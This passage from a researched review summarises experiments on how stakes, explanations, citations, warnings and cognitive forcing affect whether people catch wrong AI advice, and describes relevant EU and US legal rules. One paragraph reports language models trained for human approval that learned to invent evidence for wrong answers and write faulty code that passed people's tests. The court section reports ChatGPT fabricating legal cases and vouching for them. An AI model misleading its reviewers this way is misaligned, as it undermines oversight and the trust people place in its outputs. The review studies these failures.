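The raised-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis when they had AI support, but they were no more accurate and followed more of the wrong recommendations. Their median RSR, which measures how often people kept a right answer when given wrong advice, was 0.33, compared with 0.42 in the low-stakes group. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). Their median RAIR, which measures how often people switched to right advice, was 0.67, compared with 0.61, a difference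 that could easily be due to chance.

The two medians add up to 1.03 under low stakes and 1.00 under raised stakes, about the total for someone who can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones. This is only a rough guide, but it suggests that neither group was very good at telling them apart.

Johnson also examined how decision time related to the outcome when a participant was right at first and the AI was wrong. Under low stakes, taking one standard deviation longer roughly tripled the odds of keeping the right answer (an odds ratio of 3.09). Tripling the odds would raise a 33% chance to 60%, for example. Under raised stakes, participants who took longer were no more likely to keep the right answer. The statistical model multiplies the odds ratio by 0.32 for this group, which gives about 0.99, and a ratio of 1 would mean no relationship.

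Johnson concludes that when the stakes were raised, participants deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated. But the estimates imply only that longer deliberation stopped helping, and that the odds of keeping a right answer were lower overall. Johnson also did not assign decision times at random, so a long decision may reflect a difficult image or an anxious participant.

The result is surprising because the raised-stakes group had a better financial reason to challenge the AI. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 70% of the time, enough to earn part of the smaller bonus but none of the larger one. Johnson suggests that participants who couldn't confirm their own judgement may have deferred to the AI under pressure, perhaps because this let them share responsibility. A pharmacist could have a similar motive if following the hospital's software would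 be easier to defend after a bad outcome than overriding it.

The experiment is too small to establish that raising the stakes does harm. Each participant saw only 12 wrong recommendations, so the difference in RSR is at most about one creature per person. Both groups also gave the diagnosis a median importance rating of 5 out of 5, so the stakes may have felt similar to them. The experiment is better evidence that an organisation shouldn't treat extra time as proof of a better check.

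### Declining to answer

People can also respond to high stakes by declining to act until they know more. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this response with 3,132 participants. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong.

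In the first two experiments, where mistakes carried no penalty, participants declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions when they had no AI, but only 6% and 3% when they could consult it. In the other three, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Under that rule, answering makes money on average only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

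In Study 3, these participants got a reminder of the payments at every question. The table shows the results for the average question. The share of wrong answers is calculated from the other two figures.

| | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Right | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Wrong | 40% | 32% | 87% | 76% |

Having money at stake made participants with access to the AI ask for its advice less often (on 4.53 of the six questions, down from 5.27) and give fewer wrong answers. But they still declined to answer far less often than people who had no AI and nothing to lose. Under the stated payment rule, a typical participant with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for a participant without it and nothing for someone who declined every question.

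The researchers predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of stakes on declining, but they found no significant evidence of this in any of the three experiments. In Study 3, higher stakes raised the rate of declining by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 with it. The main problem was that AI had already reduced people's willingness to decline almost to zero.

Confidence may explain part of this, because a person who feels sure of an answer has little reason to check it, even when the stakes are high. In Study 2, participants rated how sure they were of each answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Without stakes, the average was 30 for those without AI and 76 for those with it. With stakes, the averages were 38 and 74.

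The same payments had no significant effect on declining in Study 2, where the researchers explained them only once. Study 3 added reminders, but it also dropped the confidence ratings, which may have encouraged people to guess. We therefore can't tell from these two studies how much the reminders contributed.

In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically, so participants who received it couldn't avoid seeing it. Stakes still doubled their share of right answers, from 7% to 14%, so they must have overridden the advice more often. But because nearly all of it was wrong, any general distrust of the AI would have improved their results. The experiments can't show whether stakes made people better at recognising wrong advice or just less willing to follow any advice.

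### Pay combined with feedback

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, can separate these two possibilities because their AI assistant was sometimes right. In three experiments with 1,372 participants in total, people solved seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had secretly instructed to give either the right answer or the tempting one, with a short rationale.

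In Study 1, people without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People who could consult it solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it for about half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. People with the assistant were also more confident, rating their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people without it. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical adoption of AI answers "cognitive surrender".

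Emergencies often raise the stakes and shorten the time available. Study 2 tested time pressure by giving some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without the assistant, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 32.6%. People followed wrong advice about as often with the time limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). But when people under time pressure rejected a wrong answer, they often failed to find the right one. In an analysis of all three studies, people under time pressure who had consulted a faulty assistant rejected its answer and solved the puzzle in only 6.2% of cases.

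Study 3 tested incentives with 450 participants. One group received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The other group received neither bonuses nor feedback. Among participants who consulted the assistant, the share who rejected its wrong answers rose from 20.0% without bonuses and feedback to 42.3% with them. The share who followed its right answers also rose, from 87.6% to 92.2%, so these participants hadn't simply become more suspicious.

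The experiment can't show how much of this improvement came from the money, because everyone who received the money also received the feedback. Feedback gives people information that higher stakes don't. The assistant was wrong about half the time, and people who followed it and then saw "incorrect" learned that it was unreliable. People would also have learned from the feedback that their first thought was often wrong. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving four groups pay, feedback, both or neither. Comparing the groups on only the first puzzle would also isolate the effect of pay, since nobody had received feedback yet, but it would use just one answer from each person.

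Some evidence suggests that participants mainly became better at solving puzzles. On a puzzle without the assistant, accuracy was 42.4% in the group without pay or feedback and 64.2% in the group with both. When the assistant was faulty, accuracy rose less, from 30.7% to 45.5%. The gap in accuracy between puzzles with a correct assistant and those with a faulty one hardly changed, from 38 percentage points to 36.

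Even an improvement of this size might not be enough in practice. Suppose the pharmacist's quick read had the same error rates as the participants in Study 3, and a wrong dose would lose 10,000. If the quick read caught 20.0% of wrong doses and rejected 12.4% of right ones, it would be worth about −84, worse than not checking at all (−25). If it caught 42.3% and rejected 7.8%, it would be worth about 49, which is still less than the recalculation (70).

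### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments raised the stakes in different ways and gave participants different opportunities to respond.

| Experiment | How the stakes rose | What participants could do about a doubtful output | Was effort measured apart from accuracy? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson | Larger bonus, stricter target, life-threatening disease | Look again at the image or consult a downloaded guide | Yes, as decision time | Longer decisions, more wrong advice followed |
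| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 3 | 10 cents won or lost per answer, with reminders | Decline to answer, or not ask the AI | Partly, as requests for AI advice | Fewer requests, fewer wrong answers |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 3 | 20 cents and a lottery entry per right answer, plus feedback | Work through the puzzle | Partly, as use of the assistant | More wrong advice rejected |
| Kupfer and colleagues | Statement that participants were responsible | Examine the applicants' data | Yes, as several measures of checking | No increase in checking |

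The results most likely differ because effort was more useful in some tasks than in others. Someone who distrusts an answer to a logic puzzle can check it with arithmetic. In the film experiments, people could avoid a loss by admitting that they didn't know. The participants who diagnosed creatures had to choose one of two diagnoses, and looking longer at an ambiguous image may not have made it clearer. Holstein and colleagues cite research showing that performance pay improves work only on tasks where more effort leads to better results.

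This explanation doesn't fit the flight simulation, where students could have caught every wrong directive by looking at a gauge but followed most of them. People may not think to check when an automated system has already told them what to do. The researchers also didn't test the explanation directly. An experiment could give people the same AI advice under low and high stakes, with and without a reliable source to check it against, and record whether they consulted that source. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether their participants looked up answers elsewhere, and Shaw and Nave told online participants not to use outside help.

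### What small payments can't show

A pharmacist who could injure a patient may take more care than a study participant with 10 or 20 cents at stake. Benjamin Enke and colleagues tested whether larger payments improve reasoning in *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* (2023). They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi reasoning problems, including puzzles like those Shaw and Nave used. Some students could earn more than a month's income for a right answer. They spent about 40% longer on the problems than students who weren't paid for accuracy, but their answers were only slightly better or no better. The students had no AI advice, but the result suggests that even very large rewards may increase effort more than accuracy. It also makes it less likely that 20 cents alone produced the improvement in Shaw and Nave's third study.

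Experts can respond better to higher stakes when they have useful information to examine. Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper (2015) asked loan officers at Indian banks to assess real loan applications whose outcomes the researchers already knew. Officers whose pay depended strongly on the results examined the applications more carefully and made more profitable decisions. The effect was weaker when the officers had to wait for their pay. This experiment didn't involve AI either, but many professionals who use AI are like the officers who had to wait. A lender may not discover for years that a loan was bad, and a pharmacist may never learn that a dose was wrong.

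Laboratory payments are also a poor substitute for the possibility of hurting someone. They don't reproduce a pharmacist's fear of harming a patient, which may prompt more care than any bonus could, or fear of a lawsuit, which may lead the pharmacist to do whatever the approved software recommends. Field studies would be more informative but are difficult, because a hospital can't randomly assign some patients to suffer more from a mistake. It could instead plant errors in prescriptions for dangerous and relatively harmless drugs, compare how often the same pharmacists catch them in each group, and stop any missed errors before they reach a patient.

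Comparing the same people across different cases would also address a gap in the research. Each participant in the experiments by Johnson, by Marcoccia and colleagues and by Shaw and Nave worked at a single level of stakes, so none had to decide which outputs deserved more care. In their review of research on false information from chatbots, Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the category of content. A study that uses only medical questions, for example, can't show whether people check medical answers more carefully than trivial ones.

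### Leaving people to adjust their own checking

A hospital could tell its pharmacists to use their judgement and check more carefully when a mistake would be serious. For this to work, the pharmacists have to notice that the stakes are high, put in more effort as a result, and check in a way that reveals the error. The experiments give reasonable support only for the increase in effort.

Pharmacists may not notice that a case is dangerous, because the output often doesn't show the danger, as with the vancomycin dose. They may have to do part of the check just to learn that the case needs one. Those who do notice may respond by rereading the recommendation more slowly. That may not help, since Johnson's participants spent longer on their decisions without making better ones.

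It is safer for the hospital to decide in advance which doses pharmacists must recalculate and from which sources, and to give them time to do it. Pharmacists should still be free to add checks, because they will sometimes notice a danger that no rule anticipated. But the hospital shouldn't let them skip a required recalculation because a dose looks right or they feel sure of it. In the film experiments, people with AI advice felt far surer of their answers even though they were wrong far more often.

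## Which explanations and interfaces help people catch errors?

A hospital that requires pharmacists to recalculate certain doses still has to decide what its software should show beside "1,500 mg". The software could add reasons, sources, a confidence score or a warning, or it could withhold the dose until the pharmacist has thought about the case. Experiments on these options seem to contradict one another, but most fit the hypothesis that an explanation helps people catch errors when it makes checking an answer less work than doing the task from scratch. Otherwise, it gives them more to read or makes a wrong answer more convincing.

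### Checking a route through a maze

Earlier experiments had repeatedly failed to show that explanations reduce overreliance on AI. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that people decide how to use an AI's answer by weighing the effort of each option against its benefits. They can accept the answer without effort, work out the problem alone, or use the explanation to check the AI's answer. On this account, accepting an answer unchecked is often a strategic choice rather than an unavoidable bias.

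They tested this with mazes like the one in Fok and Weld's example. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one of them. It was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In the first experiment, with 340 participants, the highlighted route made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In 50 by 50 mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits and gave more right answers. The route saves little effort in a small maze, which is easy to solve without it. A large maze takes much longer to solve, but following a line through it is still fairly easy.

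The researchers then made the explanation harder to use by replacing the line with written directions, such as "left, left, up". The directions contained the same information, but people had to match each word to a step in the maze. They accepted more wrong exits than people who saw the line, and about as many as people who got no explanation. In a small follow-up, the researchers turned the line blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

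In another experiment, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each large maze they got right, and they accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus was larger. This fits the experiments on stakes, where incentives seemed to help most when extra effort could reveal the error.

But mazes are close to an ideal case for the hypothesis. An unbroken route proves that the exit is right, and the researchers made sure that every wrong suggestion came with a visible break in the route. Few real explanations work like this, because an explanation for a wrong answer can consist entirely of true statements. The experiments are good evidence that people use an easy, conclusive check when they have one, but not of how often real systems can provide one.

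### Explanations that persuade

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran one of the earlier experiments that found no benefit from explanations. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Previous studies had mostly used AI systems far more accurate than people, so an explanation could raise accuracy just by making people agree with the AI more often. Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as a person.

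On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI didn't significantly change accuracy (88%). Explanations by human experts didn't significantly improve it either.

These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The effort of checking an explanation could explain the lack of an overall benefit. Following a written argument about an LSAT question takes about as much effort as working through the question, and only 2% of participants on that task reported using the explanations to check the AI. On the reviews, some participants used the highlighted words to skim, which saved effort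 but meant skipping text that might have exposed a mistake.

People accepted more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, and the effort of checking doesn't explain why. A fluent paragraph in favour of an answer gives people a reason to believe it, whether or not the answer is true. The written directions in the maze experiments didn't make people accept more wrong answers, probably because "left, left, up" isn't an argument.

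Heatmaps can also fail to help people catch errors. In Sarah Jabbour and colleagues' study of deliberately biased predictions, some clinicians saw the predictions with a heatmap, an image that marks the parts of an X-ray that influenced the model. The heatmaps could have revealed the bias, because they sometimes marked features unrelated to the disease, such as low bone density. But they raised accuracy by only about two percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians who see a heatmap still have to interpret the X-ray to know whether the diagnosis is right. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) cites another study in which heatmaps made radiologists defer faster to both right and wrong diagnoses.

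### When more information hides the mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on the effects of showing people exactly how a model works. The 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price, but some also saw the model's formula, which in its simplest version used only the floor area and the number of bathrooms.

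The model's formula added $350,000 for every bathroom. One of the test apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so its bathrooms alone added $1,050,000 and the predicted price was far too high. Participants who could see the formula gave estimates closer to the model's price than participants who saw only the prediction, even though the formula showed why that price was too high. A second experiment with lower prices produced the same result.

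The researchers suspected the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a message saying that the apartment had an unusual number of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the price more, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at it. The formula also did no measurable harm in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. Both results suggest that people need to notice what is unusual about a case before they can use information about the model.

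These participants were members of the public paid a flat fee, so they had little reason to work through a formula. A formula can still help someone looking for a model's weaknesses. The researchers used the model's formula to work out which apartments it would misprice.

Everyone in these experiments saw the inputs, and showing the formula made the mistake harder to notice. Showing the pharmacist that the software used a weight of 95 kg could therefore still help, but it would probably help more if the screen also highlighted that the patient weighed 62 kg last week.

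### Sources and visible contradictions

Chatbots often provide links to sources, which should make their answers easier to check. Kim and colleagues tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They asked 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, and showed them responses from a fictional AI system that was right half the time. The table shows how often people chose the right answer.

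| What the AI's response contained | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Because there were only two possible answers, the last column is also the detection rate. Showing sources raised this rate by ten percentage points, but adding an explanation removed most of the gain.

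The best combination depends on how accurate the AI is and how much harm a missed error does, so an interface that works well for everyday questions could be a bad one for drug doses. If people behaved as they did in this experiment, sources alone would produce more right answers than sources with an explanation only if the AI was right less than about 57% of the time. But if missing a wrong answer were ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, sources alone would be better if the AI was right less than about 93% of the time.

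Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source chose the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the sources may not account for the whole difference. Even the people who clicked usually accepted the wrong answer, although the sources were real and mostly accurate. A link makes a document easier to find, but the reader still has to find the relevant sentence and understand it.

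Some of the AI's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One response claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People rejected 30.3% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 16.7% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions produced contradictions, and they may have been easier in other ways. Even when the explanation contradicted itself, people accepted about 70% of the wrong answers.

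### When a citation makes a wrong answer convincing

Chanda and colleagues studied what happens when experts do read the sources. They built CORA, an AI system that answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. The physicians first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages. They recorded whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

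The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Overall, RAIR and RSR were both about 64%. Those figures look well balanced, but they changed greatly with the physician's opinion of the citations:

| Physician's judgement of the citations | Switched to CORA's right answer (RAIR) | Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong (RSR) |
|---|---|---|
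| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supported CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians were much more likely to follow CORA's answer when they thought a citation supported it, whether the answer was right or wrong. Following it was usually the better choice. Among cases where a citation seemed to support CORA's answer and only one of the two was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 (84%). But in 15 of the other 23, the physician gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one.

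The comparison is observational because Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. The physicians judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have judged its citations more generously. The two RSR groups had only 23 and 25 cases, with 95% confidence intervals of 17% to 53% and 79% to 100%. The intervals don't overlap, so a real difference seems likely, but its size is very uncertain and the citations may not have caused it.

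The study also doesn't show how much the citations contributed to the overall improvement, because every physician saw them and some may have corrected their answers just because they had a second chance to think. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 cases and that physicians finished with the right answer in only 31 of those 92 (34%). They would have scored 87.5% overall by accepting every answer from CORA.

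This result adds a condition to the cost-of-checking hypothesis. An easy check is useful only if its result would be different when the answer is wrong. Looking for a break in a maze route meets this condition, because a break shows that the route is wrong. In this experiment, physicians had to judge every passage, and software had already highlighted the relevant sentences, so checking was unusually easy. But a passage can discuss the right disease and drug without settling the question, so confirming that it is on topic doesn't meet the condition.

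An AI system that selects passages from an independent source, such as a guideline, may still leave out the one that contradicts its answer. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) designed an interface that shows food scientists the evidence behind an AI's answer before the answer itself. In a study with six users, some traced problems back to the evidence or noticed gaps in it. But users had no way to notice that a fact was missing from the evidence if they didn't already know it.

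Training can make wrong answers even more persuasive. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models to produce answers that people would approve, then asked people to judge the answers within a few minutes. The training didn't make the models better at the tasks, but it increased the share of wrong answers that people approved by about 24 percentage points on reading-comprehension questions and 18 points on programming problems. The models had learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried. Reviewers who caught most of one model's errors may therefore catch fewer of its successor's.

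### Confidence scores, highlighting and warnings

A confidence score may help people decide which answers to check, though it can't show that an answer is right. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, some participants said they trusted the AI only above a certain confidence level, typically between 80% and 90%. The researchers also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. This made people agree with the AI less often in those cases, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their accuracy didn't significantly improve.

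Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three other displays in an experiment with 400 participants. The first was a permanent warning that encouraged people to verify the answer, the second highlighted the words the model was least sure of, and the third presented the reasoning but left people to work out the answer it implied. Participants answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with advice. The table counts people as following the advice about the jars if they moved their estimates more than halfway towards it.

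| Display | RAIR, LSAT | RSR, LSAT | RAIR, jars | RSR, jars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 44% | 80% | 39% |
| Warning | 71% | 56% | 74% | 47% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% | 80% | 42% |
| Implied answer | 58% | 63% | 45% | 55% |

On the LSAT questions, all three displays helped people resist wrong advice, but highlighting and implied answers also seemed to make them follow less of the right advice. Only the warning significantly improved the balance between resisting wrong advice and following right advice, and no display did so for the jars. Implied answers took much longer to use, and people who saw highlighted words rated the advice less favourably than people who saw ordinary advice. Highlighting is also easy to misread, because a model can give a low probability to a word in a true claim when other words would fit, and a high probability to every word in a false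 claim.

The warning's success on two LSAT questions is weak evidence for relying on warnings. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the devices they reviewed. In one experiment, the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. A warning that appears beside every answer doesn't show people which answers need checking.

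Descriptions of where a system tends to fail are more promising. Ángel Cabrera and colleagues (2023) told people how accurate an AI system was on particular kinds of cases while they identified fake reviews and classified satellite images and birds. Blanchard and colleagues report that such descriptions helped people find the AI's errors and rely on it more appropriately. For example, the dosing software could warn that its recommendations are often too high for patients whose kidney function has changed in the past day. A pharmacist would then know which patients to worry about and which laboratory result to look up. But the hospital can only describe weaknesses it has already discovered.

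### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing adds a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer, without giving them more information about it. Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), using an AI system that suggested healthier ingredients for meals. Some participants had to choose an ingredient before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to click a button to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it.

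The first step of the task was to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. When the AI got this wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion and explanation followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. People given cognitive forcing followed it 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. People without AI found the right ingredient in the same meals 49% of the time. Cognitive forcing therefore undid only part of the harm from the wrong suggestions. It made no difference to accuracy across all the meals, including those where the AI was right.

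This experiment only partly supports cognitive forcing's reputation for being unpopular. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate suggestions (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. More concerning, participants who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A hospital that chose its software based on pharmacists' preferences might therefore choose a version that makes errors harder to catch.

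Later tests are less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained planted errors. Some participants first answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some about what would happen if a step changed, some about both, and some answered no questions. They conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most. People who answered these questions accepted significantly fewer faulty drafts than people who answered the "what if" questions, but not significantly fewer than people who answered none. An analysis that adjusted for differences between participants also linked the questions about assumptions to less accurate feedback. Participants rated the two sets of questions together as most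 helpful.

*Who Does What?* (2026) also cites research in which cognitive forcing may have made automation bias worse. The effect probably depends on whether the extra step leads people to information that could expose the error. Writing down their own estimate made people look at the apartment before they saw the model's price. Waiting 30 seconds or answering an abstract question about a plan may only add work. Even answering first doesn't always help. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who answered before seeing the AI's answer scored no higher than those who saw it first.

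### What a high-stakes interface should show

The dosing software should show the pharmacist the facts that could prove its recommendation wrong. These include the weight and kidney result it used, with the time and source of each, next to the latest readings from the scales and the laboratory. It should flag any large difference between them, and any feature of the patient that is unusual or has led to errors before. If it cites a guideline, it should display the sentence that determines the dose, or a notice that it found no such sentence.

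As an invented example, suppose comparing the inputs costs 120 and catches 80% of wrong doses. With the earlier figures and a loss of 10,000 from a wrong dose, using the software with this check would be worth 255, compared with 125 with the quick read and 70 with a full recalculation. If the software also displayed a persuasive paragraph that lowered the detection rate to 60%, the value would fall from 255 to 155.

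At higher stakes, a cheap comparison isn't enough. If a wrong dose caused a loss of 100,000, the comparison would be worth −645, while the full recalculation would still be worth 25. The interface should then make the recalculation easier, for example by opening the hospital's dosing formula with the newest laboratory result filled in and a space for a newly measured weight. If this halved the cost of the recalculation to 200 and the detection rate stayed at 99%, its value would rise to 225. The software should hide its own dose until the pharmacist has finished, so that it doesn't influence the calculation.

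The main screen should leave out anything that makes the dose more convincing without making it easier to check, such as a fluent justification, citations that match the topic but don't support the dose, or a confidence score that is nearly the same for every patient. The model's full formula should be available to the specialists who test the software, but the pharmacist shouldn't have to read past it to find the patient's weight. A general warning does little harm, but the hospital shouldn't count it as a safeguard.

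Most of the evidence for this design comes from members of the public working on mazes, apartments and quiz questions, and none of the experiments tested all its parts together on a ward. So before adopting it, a hospital should compare it with a plain display of the dose. It should judge each display by how many wrong doses pharmacists catch and how many right ones they reject, rather than by which display they prefer.

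## What do existing laws and professional rules require?

Existing laws and professional rules differ in what triggers a duty to check an AI output, what must be checked, who must check it, and whether the duty grows with the stakes, with the output's opacity, with both or with neither. The EU's AI Act and US banking guidance call for more care when the stakes are higher. Court rules on citations require the same check in every case. One rule in US medical regulation depends on whether a professional can see the reasons for an output.

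### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include safety-critical AI in products that EU law already regulates, and AI used in listed areas such as education, asylum and access to public benefits. The list reflects a judgement about how much is at stake in each use. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that a system doesn't count as high-risk just because its design makes people especially likely to over-rely on it.

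The European Commission's *Article 14* places the duty mainly on providers, the companies that develop the systems. They must design each system so that people can oversee it effectively, with measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Opacity matters only indirectly, because providers must make it possible to interpret the output correctly.

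None of this requires anyone to check a particular output. An official who understands a benefits system's limits could read its recommendation to stop a family's payments, approve it without opening the family's file, and still satisfy Article 14.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is a nearly complete rule for verification, but it doesn't specify what evidence they should check the match against. Two officers who compare the same blurred image with the same photograph may make the same mistake, so the second check adds less than an independent one would. Asking to see the person's identity documents would be a more independent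 check.

The two-person requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception lets lawmakers remove the Act's strictest check where a mistake would do the most harm, since a false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

Neither requirement applies yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including biometric identification, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

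### A duty to be aware

Article 14 also requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt this requirement will achieve much. The Act doesn't explain how to make people aware, and a provider may conclude that a notice in the manual is enough, although general warnings have done little in experiments. The organisation using the system controls many causes of automation bias, including workload and training, but Article 14 names only the provider. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the organisation shares the duty, because another article requires it to assign oversight to competent people and support them.

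The duty will also be hard to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, and a wrong decision doesn't prove it was missing, because a careful person can make the same mistake. Sometimes nobody agrees on what the right decision was. In one of Laux and Ruschemeier's examples, ten men and ten women apply for a job, and hiring software selects four men and three women for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, although the provider promised that no group's rate would fall below 80% of the highest group's. An employer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't depend on the provider's threshold. A court would struggle to decide whether a manager who approved the list had relied too much on the software. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who might check the recorded times of decisions for signs of inattention.

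But a stronger duty could also do harm. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias may lead people to reject correct outputs, an error Article 14 doesn't mention. A regulator who punished only overreliance would have made matters worse for the pathologists in the lung trial, who already erred mostly by rejecting correct predictions. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for applying the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI, which would at least allow the duty to change with the evidence.

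### Invented cases in court

Courts have written much more specific rules, largely because lawyers have cited cases that AI invented. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for a passenger suing an airline filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered yes, but this didn't verify the case because the same system had produced the citation.

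In June 2023, the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases after the airline and the court questioned them. The fine was based on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which already required lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before signing a filing. The rule applies to everyone who signs, and in a later patent case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers who had signed filings with fabricated and misrepresented authorities had violated it.

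Courts kept receiving filings that cited invented cases, and in 2026 several adopted explicit duties. The Florida Supreme Court amended its rule on what a signature means on 28 May, according to Jones Day's *Supreme Court of Florida Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2026). Anyone who signs a filing now certifies that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", as Walter quotes the rule. Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. The amendment took effect on 15 June and also covers people without lawyers, according to Rabb's *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026).

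Florida's rule applies to every filing, whether or not anyone used AI. Several local courts had previously required lawyers to disclose their use of AI. The Supreme Court of Florida said in *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) that these requirements were reasonable but had become a patchwork. Because the new rule covers every filing, nobody has to decide whether a search engine or a grammar checker counts as AI. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* lists the difficulty of defining AI as one reason the federal judiciary's wider effort to write AI rules is close to being shelved.

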